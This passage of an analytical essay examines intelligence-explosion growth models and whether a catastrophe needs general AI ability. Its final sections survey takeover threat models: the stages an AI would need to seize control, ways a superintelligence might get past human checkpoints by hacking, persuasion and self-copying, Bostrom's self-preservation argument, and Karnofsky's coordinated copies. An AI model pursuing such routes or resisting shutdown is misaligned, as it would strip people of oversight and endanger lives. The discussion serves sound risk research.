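The equation also assumes that AI does all the research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on work that AI can do and 10 on work that only people can do. If AI finished its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so research could speed up at most tenfold. Thorstad raises this kind of bottleneck as a further objection to an intelligence explosion.

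Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help with some parts of building a model much more than others, and that this will cause "growth spurts". For example, if two necessary processes each use half of a company's computing, and AI removes almost all of the computing one needs but cannot improve the other, overall efficiency doubles and then stops rising. A process may also have little room to improve. Code that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. During a spurt, the feedback could meet every test for self-sustaining acceleration but no longer do so a few months later.

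They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a model run faster. Designing a new kind of model is harder to check, and people may also keep an advantage in research taste, the sense of which problems are worth pursuing. If the remaining human tasks are like these, they could be a bottleneck for a long time.

The share of work done by humans need not stay fixed, however. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and three co-authors in which automation spreads through both software and hardware research. If automation spreads fast enough, growth can become explosive even though some tasks hold it back at every stage. The model shows that explosive growth is possible in principle, but nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation, or for how long.

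A shortage of data could also slow progress. According to Chan and colleagues, the internet is on course to have too little text to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly got around this by having models learn from their own successful attempts. This method suits AI research because a computer can often test a change quickly. It may not suit biology, where experiments have to wait for living cells to grow or react.

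### Ord's theorem on generations

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and an endless series of them would take only about 19 months in total. Taken literally, the equation predicts infinitely good software about two months after the ninth doubling, which mathematicians call a singularity. Chan and colleagues don't believe this would happen, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes it would.

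Ord argues that singular growth is harder to achieve than the equation suggests. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real feedback comes in rounds. Researchers build a system, it helps with the research, and some time later a better system comes out. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. In the 17-month calculation, even the third doubling takes less time than a three-month training run.

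His theorem concerns a series of rounds, each of which takes some time and adds something to A. A becomes infinite in a finite time if and only if

- the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total, and
- the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

Both conditions are necessary. If the rounds take infinitely long in total, only finitely many can finish by any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the gains have a finite total, A stays bounded however many rounds there are.

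If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds finish within four years. A gain of one point per round would then be enough for a singularity. But if the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, even though the rounds become arbitrarily short. Even enormous gains per round could not then produce a singularity. The same is true if rounds have any minimum length, whether a year or a second.

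Ord thinks there is probably a minimum. Some feedback loops are very short. An AI system could rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains would soon run out. Better methods for a model's main training take months to produce gains, and new technology for making chips can take decades.

A minimum time between model generations would slow growth considerably, well before the point where growth would otherwise become infinite. With Chan and colleagues' λ, β and starting pace, nine doublings take about 17 months. If the automated workforce improves only when a new model comes out, every three months, they take about 27. Growth still accelerates, but it never reaches a singularity. Companies may find ways around some of the training time, so the nine doublings could take less than 27 months.

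How much Ord's theorem matters depends on how "intelligence explosion" is defined. Cunningham and colleagues define it as capability reaching infinity in finite time, which Ord's result makes look very unlikely. Chan and colleagues mean years of progress compressed into months or less, which doesn't require such a singularity. Ord himself warns that even if AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

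Ord finds it quite plausible that, with a minimum generation time, each round would improve the software by a fixed proportion. Growth in an explosion might then speed up as AI shortened the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential once they could get no shorter, and finally level off as the software approached some limit. He warns that measurements over a short period can't confirm or rule out a singularity, because it depends on how the whole process continues.

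### A reproduction number for AI research

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a number for AI research similar to the reproduction number of an outbreak, which is the average number of people each patient infects. The number is the amount by which an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, multiplied by the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and training, and divided by how much harder the next improvement has become. Suppose that a small improvement could raise research productivity by 3 per cent, that two thirds of the gain survives, and that further progress becomes 1.6 per cent harder. The reproduction number is then 3 × 2/3 ÷ 1.6, or 1.25. Because this is above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones.

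Burtsev's number is closely related to r. It equals λ/β if AI does all the research, there is no delay, and ability means the logarithm of A. His model adds a delay before an improvement helps to produce the next one, and allows the feedback to get stronger or weaker over time.

In his basic model, spending more money or hiring more people speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. Fast progress is therefore not evidence that AI research is sustaining its own acceleration, and research that has just passed the threshold may look no different from before. Delay limits what spending can achieve. With a reproduction number of 1.25 and a six-month delay, a small lead could double no faster than about once every year and a half, however large the budget.

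Burtsev assumes that any one approach to AI has a limit and that progress gets much harder near it, so the reproduction number eventually drops below 1. A new approach could raise the limit and start another burst.

Burtsev ran several scenarios with arbitrary thresholds for AGI and superintelligence. Without feedback, getting from AGI to superintelligence took 72 years. Weak feedback, with a reproduction number that never reached 1, cut this to 53 years, and feedback 30 times stronger cut it to less than six months. These are not forecasts, because he chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate different kinds of takeoff, and nobody has measured it. But they show that feedback too weak to sustain itself could still bring superintelligence forward by almost two decades.

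The model also bears on Hanson and Yudkowsky's argument about whether one project would pull ahead. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.8 from its own work and gains 0.3 from the other's advances. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together their number is 1.1, so an explosion could happen across an industry without happening inside any one company.

### How strong the feedback is now

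Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether AI research has already passed the threshold. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many test results into one score. For self-sustaining acceleration, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

returns to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms.

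They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They put the last quantity at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With returns of 1, research effort has to at least double each time efficiency doubles, or ideas will become harder to find faster than research effort grows. A gain of 4.5 points therefore has to roughly double research effort, which is an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

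For comparison, they took the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. Studies at the start of that period had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, so the feedback appears too weak. To reach 15 per cent a point, the engineers would have needed to become more than nine times as productive.

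The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from the engineers' own estimates, and research also needs things besides their labour, so total output would rise by less. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, so the latest point on the index could be worth more. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

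The 15 per cent threshold also depends on setting the returns to research, r in the growth equation, at 1. If r were 1.4, close to Chan and colleagues' value, the threshold would be about 11 per cent. If it were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would be about 8 per cent, and the observed 9 per cent would exceed it. These substitutions are inexact because Cunningham and colleagues count computing as well as labour among the research inputs. Still, the finding that AI research has not reached the threshold depends on the value of r, which is poorly known.

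The calculation leaves out the revenue and investment that better AI brings in. Companies can spend this money on more computers, which help produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could push the total feedback past the threshold when software alone falls short, though they expect it to work more slowly. The calculation also uses one score for all of an AI system's abilities, although a system could get much better at AI research without improving as much at everything else.

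## Models in which only some abilities accelerate

Researchers who model AI progress usually measure it with a single number. Genewein and colleagues, for example, multiply the yearly gains from better chips (1.5 times), higher spending on chips (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times) into one figure for "effective compute", which they round down to tenfold growth a year. A rise in such a number implies that AI is improving at medicine and diplomacy as well as at AI research, even if nothing in the model's feedback loop improves medicine or diplomacy.

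### A loop that needs only one ability

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability (C₁), the ability to improve AI algorithms, from broad capability (C₂), the ability to do work that raises economic output. Increases in algorithmic efficiency (A) raise both, but only C₁ helps to increase A further. The feedback loop therefore runs between A and C₁, and C₂ is a by-product.

Algorithms keep accelerating, with no extra staff or hardware, if

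(elasticity of progress to A) + (elasticity of progress to C₁) × (elasticity of C₁ to A) > 1.

"Progress" here means the rate at which A improves. The first term is the direct effect of past progress, which can make further improvements easier or harder to find. The product of the other two terms is the strength of the loop through narrow capability.

This condition does not include C₂. AI research could therefore speed up for years while AI got hardly any better at running a hospital, and someone who watched only economic output might not notice the speedup. Cunningham and colleagues admit that such a clean split is a strong simplification. Skills such as reading carefully and planning ahead are useful for AI research and for almost everything else.

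### When broad ability accelerates too

The growth rate of broad ability (C₂) is the rate at which algorithms (A) improve, multiplied by the pass-through, which is the percentage gain in C₂ from a 1 per cent gain in A. If the pass-through stays constant, broad ability accelerates whenever algorithmic progress does. If it shrinks as algorithms improve, broad ability may grow more slowly even while algorithmic progress speeds up.

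Cunningham and colleagues use the term "superelasticity" for the percentage change in the pass-through when A rises by 1 per cent. Broad ability accelerates if the sum of the superelasticity and the left side of the earlier condition is greater than 1.

Suppose the left side is 1.3, algorithms improve by 10 per cent a month, and the pass-through is 0.5, so broad ability grows by 5 per cent a month. By the time A has risen eightfold, algorithms are improving by about 18.7 per cent a month. What happens to broad ability depends on the superelasticity:

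| Superelasticity | Pass-through after the eightfold rise | Monthly growth of broad ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 9.3% |
| −0.2 | 0.33 | 6.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.18 | 3.3% |

In the last row, algorithms improve almost twice as fast as at the start, but broad ability grows a third more slowly. An acceleration stays narrow only if the pass-through keeps falling. If the pass-through were low but constant, at 0.1, growth in broad ability would still speed up, from 1 per cent a month at the start to 1.9 per cent by the end.

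Cunningham and colleagues think it could fall because of a shortage of data. Making models larger in the usual way might be enough to surpass people at optimising algorithms, since computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, but it might not be enough in practical fields with little data to learn from.

Nobody has measured the superelasticity of broad ability. Cunningham and colleagues guess that it is close to zero for capability as a whole, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by a roughly constant amount each time training compute has multiplied by a given factor. This is weak evidence about C₂, because the inference assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, and because the index combines test results, which are easiest to get for tasks with clear answers. The index could keep rising steadily while the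 pass-through to messier work fell.

Whether broad ability accelerates can also depend entirely on the scale used to measure it. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points to an index. Those points are a 3 per cent gain for a system that scores 150 but a 1.5 per cent gain for one that scores 300, so the pass-through falls. Cunningham and colleagues instead treat 4.5 points as the same proportional gain in ability at any score, which makes the pass-through constant. The condition for the narrow loop doesn't have this problem, because the units of C₁ cancel out. For broad ability, Cunningham and colleagues suggest a definition based on economic value, which at least has a natural unit.

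### Tasks with checkable answers

In practice, an acceleration would probably extend beyond AI research. Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that AI would advance quickly on all tasks where a computer can easily check the result, including much of mathematics, most coding and the optimisation of algorithms, while work that is harder to check would lag behind. They imagine AI solving long-standing problems in mathematics and making breakthroughs in computational chemistry that lead to new materials, while progress in messier fields stays slow.

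This middle case would affect the economy, since software and new materials are valuable. Progress would also be extremely uneven, which matters for the danger from narrow systems. Cyber attack is probably among the abilities that would accelerate, because an attempt to break into a computer usually has a clear result that software can often check within seconds. Much of biology probably isn't, because its experiments are slower.

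The fast group may also grow. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The version that has worked best for mathematics and code needs a verifier, a program that can reliably judge the answer. *RLPR* (2025) proposes replacing the verifier's reward with the probability that the model assigns to a known good answer. Other researchers judge open-ended replies against explicit criteria, and *CARE-RL* (2026) describes a wider shift towards training on many fields with several kinds of reward. These methods help when somebody can supply a good answer or describe one, but they help less with tasks such as choosing a diplomatic strategy whose merits nobody will know for ten years.

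### Growth spurts

Even the narrow loop may accelerate only in growth spurts, if AI improves one process needed for training and not another. Cunningham and colleagues give an equation for two such processes whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Suppose both start at 1, and AI can improve only A₂.

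| A₂ | Overall efficiency A | Gain in A from another 1% on A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01% |

A tenfold gain in A₂ raises overall efficiency only from 0.50 to 0.91. No gain in A₂, however large, can more than double it.

The acceleration ends long before A gets near that limit. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in overall efficiency produces AI that speeds up progress on A₂ by 4 per cent, and past progress on A₂ makes further progress neither easier nor harder. This feedback easily meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration at the start, but no longer meets it once A₂ has risen by 50 per cent and overall efficiency by only 20 per cent. If the feedback were 21 per cent instead of 4, the acceleration would last until A₂ reached 10, when almost all of the possible gain in overall efficiency would already have been made.

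At the start, doubling A₁ would raise overall efficiency by 33 per cent. Once A₂ has reached 10, doubling A₁ raises it by 83 per cent, so a company has much more reason to move its people and computers to the neglected process. If AI then became useful there too, a second growth spurt could begin. Such a takeoff might include several periods of acceleration separated by long plateaus, and a forecaster who measured only one acceleration or plateau could badly misjudge how long the takeoff would last.

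Cunningham and colleagues have not yet combined their two models, but they think it plausible that the parts of training AI improves most are also the parts that matter least for broad ability. If so, AI researchers might get very good at raising benchmark scores without producing a model that learns efficiently in an unfamiliar setting.

### From a narrow skill to general ability

One reading of these models is that a narrow takeoff soon becomes a general one. AI research is a narrow skill, but it produces AI systems, which can have any skill. A system that was superhuman only at AI research could build a successor that was superhuman at medicine, much as I. J. Good thought a machine that designed machines would lead to everything else. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that, while trying to raise a benchmark score, discovers an algorithm that learns from very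 few examples and keeps learning while in use. Such an algorithm would greatly reduce the need for data, which was the main reason to expect broad ability to lag.

On the other reading, the takeoff stays narrow for a long time. A better learning algorithm still needs data. If the only way to find out whether a treatment works is to give it to patients and wait five years, a better algorithm might need fewer patients, but the trial would still take five years. Discovering an algorithm that learns from very few examples may also take the research taste that automated researchers lack, in which case AI would be worst at the discoveries that would broaden its abilities.

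These readings disagree mainly about how much experience of a field an AI system needs to become good at it. Training on mathematics and code should help a great deal in other fields if expertise is mostly good reasoning, but much less if experts rely mainly on what they have learned from their own successes and failures. Researchers have begun to test this on a small scale by training models on tasks whose answers can be checked and then giving them other kinds of work.

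### How far training on checkable tasks carries over

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning-tuned models. Most of the models that did well at mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other fields. Training method seemed to explain much of the difference, so the researchers trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics in different ways.

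One way was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model. This raised its mathematics scores but damaged other abilities. Its score on a test of following instructions, for example, fell from 69 per cent to about 42. With reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, the model improved more at mathematics, scored 70 per cent on the instruction test, and rose from 30 to 41 per cent on a coding test.

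Huan and colleagues summarise the result in a "transferability index", the average proportional gain on other tasks divided by that on mathematics. For tasks that need little reasoning, the index was 29 per cent after reinforcement learning. This figure overstates how evenly the gains spread, because nearly nine tenths of it comes from one test of conversational questions, on which the model's score rose from only 10 per cent to 28 per cent. Without that test, the index would be about 5 per cent.

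*REASONING GYM* (2025) reports transfer between several kinds of puzzle. Training on algorithmic tasks improved algebra by 29 per cent and geometry by 22 per cent. Training on games also improved algebra by 22 per cent, even though the models made poor progress on the games themselves. But a computer can check the answers to all of these puzzles, so the results show that gains spread within the fast group, which the middle case already assumes.

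*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compares results in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and questions about tables. Models improved readily at mathematics, code and science, which are common in their earlier training, when the new training came from another field. Selecting harder training problems improved performance in the same field but reduced transfer to others, so a developer who trains for the best mathematics score may give up some breadth.

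*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the two readings. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on sets of 5,000 prompts, varying both the prompts and the source of the reward. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model, a second AI system trained on people's preferences to score whole replies. They compared the results with General-Reasoner, a model of the same size that another team had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, drawn from many fields. The table gives some of the scores as percentages.

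| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| General-Reasoner | 77.0 | 85.4 | 30.3 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics alone raised the model's conversation score from about 4 to 30. General-Reasoner used 46 times as many checkable questions but scored no higher, while training on conversation raised the score to 61. This is roughly what we would expect if pass-through falls, so that early gains on checkable tasks carry over but later ones don't.

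Conversation training also improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. One explanation is that the base model had already learned a good deal of mathematics from text, and almost any sensible training brought it out. Yin and colleagues found that the gains came from fewer reasoning mistakes rather than tidier answers. Still, a takeoff to superintelligence would need training that gives a model abilities no human text could have taught it, which is different from bringing out what it has already learned.

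These were small models giving single replies, and another language model judged the conversation. A pleasing reply is much easier to produce than a sound business strategy. There is even less evidence on long tasks. According to *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), most open research on training AI systems on many-step tasks uses a single field, usually code or mathematics, and reports gains only in that field. The experiments therefore count against the simplest version of each reading, because gains from checkable tasks spread to other tasks but, at least in small models, seem to be much smaller there than the gains from direct training.

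### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

If abilities don't spread by themselves, AI researchers could still build them one at a time. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described a future in which AI consists of a growing range of services, each with a bounded task such as translation or aerospace design. One service would develop new ones. If it could supply a service for any task a customer requested, the services together could do anything a general superintelligence could, even if no single system were general. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services". In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, he said that "comprehensive" plays the same role in his term as "general" does in AGI. He avoided "AGI" because people take it to mean an agent, a system that acts on its own goals.

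Recursive self-improvement doesn't require such an agent either. Drexler pointed out that AI research already consists of separate tasks, such as searching for better network designs and testing the results, and that different tools can automate each one. The research process then improves itself without any machine rewriting its own code.

Drexler also distinguished the ability to learn from competence. A perfectly general learning algorithm would let a system acquire any skill, but the system would not have a given skill until it had spent the time, information and computing needed to learn it. A and C₂ differ in the same way. He expected basic research to run fast with little human guidance, but he expected applications to need a lot of guidance, since people have to say what they want and whether they got it.

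Suppose the service that develops other services could work on 1,000 kinds of task at once. For 900 of them, it can test its work on a computer and finish in a week. The other 100 depend on results from the outside world and take five years. This is a fast takeoff by Bostrom's standard if 90 per cent counts as "virtually all" tasks. Otherwise, the takeoff lasts five years. Developing many services in parallel makes the first 900 available sooner, but the last ones still can't be finished until the slowest tests are done.

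*RSI-Master* (2026) describes an automated system that resembles a small version of Drexler's development service. The system carries out post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from a large body of text. It trained a 35-billion-parameter model that scored 4.00 on HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved research problems. That score represents only a handful of problems, but a version of the model that people had tuned scored zero. The system also improved a smaller model at professional knowledge, mathematics and coding, with a separate training run for each task. As the first reading predicts, AI research produced several different abilities, but it produced them one at a time and on tasks that already had a test.

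Language models have turned out more general than Drexler's picture of specialised services might suggest. The same model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, so developers often get a new ability without building a new system. This favours the view that broad ability comes with narrow ability, at least in subjects people have written about at length.

Narrow systems could also form a general one by working together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls this "patchwork AGI", and gives the example of a financial report that no single agent could produce but several with complementary skills could. A patchwork depends on standard ways for agents to communicate and hand over work. If only those were missing, general ability could arrive quite suddenly when somebody supplied them, even though none of the individual systems had improved. But a patchwork can't do a task for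 which no member has the skill, so it would not make up for missing data.

### Measurements that would separate the readings

The most direct test would be to measure the pass-through for several generations of AI models. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles between one generation and the next, and the economic value of what AI can do on hard-to-check tasks rises by 10 per cent. If the next doubling raised it by only 5 per cent, the superelasticity would be about −1, and algorithmic progress would have to accelerate very sharply for broad ability to accelerate at all. If the next doubling also raised it by 10 per cent, a narrow takeoff would be likely to broaden. Checking whether scores on different tests rise together would also help, but only if some of the tests cover hard-to-check work.

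Another useful figure is how much real-world experience a model needs to reach expert level in a new field. If each generation needs far fewer examples than the last, the shortage of data is going away. AI companies could also repeat Yin and colleagues' experiment with their largest models. They would train one copy only on checkable tasks and another on a mixture of tasks, then have both carry out month-long projects and have people judge the results. For the growth-spurt model, Cunningham and colleagues want to know which kinds of algorithm improve most through AI-assisted research.

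Economic statistics would be a poor early guide to progress in broad ability. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. That could mean that broad ability is lagging or that firms are slow to adopt existing AI. To tell which, researchers would need records of the tasks each firm uses AI for, linked to what the firm produces.

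Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms are improving. Governments could use those figures to detect acceleration in the narrow loop. To detect it elsewhere, they would also need companies to report how each new model performs on work that can't be tested quickly.

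## Arguments about whether a catastrophe needs general ability

If AI's abilities improve at different rates, a system could be far better than any human at virology or hacking and still be very bad at running a business. Whether such a system could cause a catastrophe depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe. Killing a great many people is easier than killing everyone, and taking lasting control of the world is a different task from either.

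### Mass casualties, loss of control and extinction

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's political order. Existential risks are the subset that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, which could happen through a lasting loss of human control as well as through extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a future in which people stay numerous and even prosperous but lose any meaningful say in where civilisation is going, with no realistic way to regain it.

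Evidence for one of these outcomes is only weak evidence for the others. The Black Death killed about half of Europe's population, and European societies recovered. People live all over the world, and some depend very little on banks or power grids. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain what happens to the survivors, and anyone who predicts a permanent loss of control has to explain why people could not later regain control.

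Sienicki and Sienicki split the chance of an existential outcome into two parts:

(chance of a catastrophe × chance that it leads to a permanent loss) + chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent, that one such catastrophe in fifty leads to extinction or another permanent loss, and that there is a 1 per cent chance of people losing control gradually without any disaster. The total existential risk is 0.2 + 1, or 1.2 per cent. Halving the chance of a catastrophe could save an enormous number of lives, but it would lower that risk only to 1.1 per cent.

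*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) distinguishes two main routes to extinction in the literature. In one, people misuse AI or have an accident with it, and the main worry is biological and chemical weapons. In the other, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests, and writers typically assume AGI or superintelligence. So two people may seem to disagree about whether a catastrophe needs general AI when one is thinking of a terrorist attack and the other of an AI takeover.

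### Why a plan fails at its weakest stage

To take control from people, an AI system would have to obtain money and computers, hide what it was doing, persuade or deceive people, overcome armed resistance, and then keep power stations and chip factories running without human help. Failing at any one of these could ruin the plan, even if the system was brilliant at the others. A system that was good at all of them would therefore be more likely to succeed than one that was superb at only a few.

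Chess engines fit the argument that a catastrophe needs general ability. They have been far better than any person for many years and are still improving, but they have not become any harder to switch off. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is superhuman at that task and does not threaten human control either.

Bostrom argued that a system with almost any final goal would have reason to preserve itself and gather resources, because it could achieve little once switched off. That would give a misaligned system a reason to resist people, but it would also need the means to do so. A chess program trained to avoid shutdown above all else could still only make chess moves.

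In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a general system would have the means to cause a catastrophe. Someone playing a much stronger chess engine cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win. They think humanity would be in that position against a superintelligence. Outside chess, a general planner is also not confined to a fixed set of moves, so if it met resistance in one place it could try somewhere else. It could even bribe the referee if that were easier than playing well, which a chess engine cannot do.

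Critics reply that people would have several chances to stop such a system, which Swoboda and colleagues call "checkpoints". They say a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy ran without them, and that it would need access to weapons. Eric Schmidt argued in 2016 that people could also turn it off, although by 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, mainly from malicious use. Swoboda and colleagues think a superintelligence could get past each checkpoint by making money on financial markets, shaping public opinion, breaking into military networks and keeping copies of itself in many places.

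Each of these answers relies on a different skill, so one of the checkpoints might still stop a system that was poor at persuasion, finance or hacking. The answers also nearly follow from the definition that Swoboda and colleagues take from Bostrom, under which a superintelligence greatly exceeds people at virtually everything. They show how much a takeover depends on breadth, but offer little evidence about a system that excels only at hacking. Even a system that excels at a task may not succeed at it. The best possible trader, for example, might find few profitable trades.

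People opposing a general planner may have AI help. In his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argued that strongly self-modifying agents would probably appear in a world that already had superintelligent-level general capabilities. Defenders could use these to search for intruders or design vaccines. A general planner might then face systems as capable as itself, and could still be stopped at its weakest stage.

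### Aguirre's three conditions

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). He defines full AGI as having all three at or above the level of the most capable people. He argues that this combination makes humans so effective and would allow AI to replace them wholesale.

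Autonomy matters because a system without it could be excellent at everything and still do nothing until somebody asked, so a person would decide whether to go ahead at each stage of a plan. Aguirre wants society to build powerful tools that don't combine all three properties. These tools could still be very disruptive, but he calls their dangers "risks we can govern", like those of other powerful technologies. He would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that have all three properties, and give developers of more limited systems some protection from that liability.

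However, a person can supply the autonomy and generality that a tool lacks. For example, someone who wanted to start an epidemic could use a superhuman virology program that had neither. Aguirre could answer that governments already know how to restrict dangerous tools, and he does want oversight of specialised systems in proportion to their risk. But even a risk that can be governed could kill millions of people if nobody governs it well.

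Aguirre also expects people to combine tools into larger systems that remain under human oversight. Like a patchwork AGI, such a system could be general even if none of its parts were. If an engineer let the tools pass work to each other without waiting for approval, the system would also be autonomous. A regulator would have to examine what customers had connected as well as what the developer sold.

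### Where a few dangerous abilities could be enough

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track AI's abilities in virology, cyber attack and fully autonomous AI research, but none of these three abilities covers every stage of a takeover.

One argument for monitoring AI systems' ability in virology is that a violent group may lack only the knowledge to carry out an attack. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the cult did this with limited expertise. It already had the members, the target and the willingness to kill, so an AI system would have needed to supply only the missing knowledge. Chin treats the human as the actor in such attacks, with a malicious person using a model's dangerous ability to produce a weapon. The model needs no goals of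 its own and no plan for surviving afterwards.

A contagious disease can also spread from person to person after its initial release, with no further skill or planning by the attacker. It can reach countries that the attacker knows nothing about, whereas an attack with conventional weapons has to overcome resistance in each new place.

Even very narrow systems can help with the technical part of causing a catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues took an AI system built to find medicines and had it propose thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. So superhuman scientific tools may not be harmless. But the system produced only designs, and somebody would still have had to make and use the chemicals.

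In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. One of his reasons was that smaller, specialised models could be at least as disruptive.

In a cyber attack, the weakest stage is often on the defenders' side. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that defenders have to find and fix every flaw, while an attacker needs only one that they missed. Power and water companies sometimes run software with known flaws for years or decades, because they can't interrupt the service or because the software's maker has gone out of business. Some damage would also last, since a burnt-out transformer can take years to replace. A long power cut across a continent could kill a great many people, but it is much harder to see how it could kill everyone or leave an AI system in charge.

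Autonomous AI research doesn't directly hurt anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed, and think that running such a process at full speed would probably lead to a loss of control. In that case, the narrow ability would lead to catastrophe by producing a system with broad ability, which would do the harm. Someone deciding what to monitor would still want to watch the research.

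Hendrycks and colleagues' own example of an AI takeover also requires broad ability. In it, an AI system hacks into humanoid robots, makes biological weapons, uses the robots to spread them, and then slowly rebuilds the world's infrastructure under its own control. They call this a simple path, but it combines hacking, biology, robotics, planning and industrial engineering. The system would also have to keep its computers running with no human technicians left, which may well be harder than the attack.

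Human mistakes can also make up for abilities that a system lacks. Swoboda and colleagues examine an argument that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, malice and overconfidence, so there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence. They reply that society could work on both problems, and that if every mistake about AI counts as a human failing, the claim becomes true but uninformative. The argument is more useful as a warning about narrow systems, because a program does not need to be good at hacking to get into a computer that someone has left unsecured.

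### Using one strength to gain others

An AI system might be able to use one strong ability to make up for its weak ones. Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that could each be very useful to a system seeking power: increasing its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system good enough at hacking could steal computing time and money, then use the money to hire people with the skills it lacked. A system good enough at increasing its own intelligence might be able to acquire the other five superpowers.

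Bostrom was unsure whether a system could have one superpower for long without gaining the others. He suspected that building a machine with any one of them would be about as hard as building one with general ability. But he could imagine exceptions, such as a specialised engineering program that designs molecular machines from a user's rough description. Such a program might give its owner weapons overwhelmingly better than anyone else's, even though it couldn't form plans itself.

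A system could also fail to turn one strength into another. Stolen money leaves traces, and hired experts may go to the police. The system would need to notice that it lacked a biologist and work out how to find one, which a program that could only hack would not do, however good it was at hacking. The argument is stronger for a system with ordinary ability in many fields and superhuman ability in one or two. This intermediate kind of system may be closer to what developers are building, since today's language models can attempt almost any mental task but do some far better than others.

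Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, went further in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), arguing that AI systems might not need superhuman ability in any field if there were enough of them. He estimated that whoever created the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If the copies shared an aim that conflicted with human interests, he argued, they could earn money, recruit human allies and set up computers where their opponents could not easily reach them. Chan and colleagues' range of 2 million to 200 million automated researchers is lower, but its low end is still about the size of China's armed forces.

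Karnofsky's argument shows that a takeover may not require any individual system to be smarter than people. It doesn't show that narrow ability is enough, because each of the AI copies he describes can do roughly what a person can. Together they might count as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. They would have to cooperate in secret, and copies of the same system would tend to share weaknesses. If one copy couldn't fool an experienced inspector, a million more might not help, unless they could keep trying.

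### A plan with six stages

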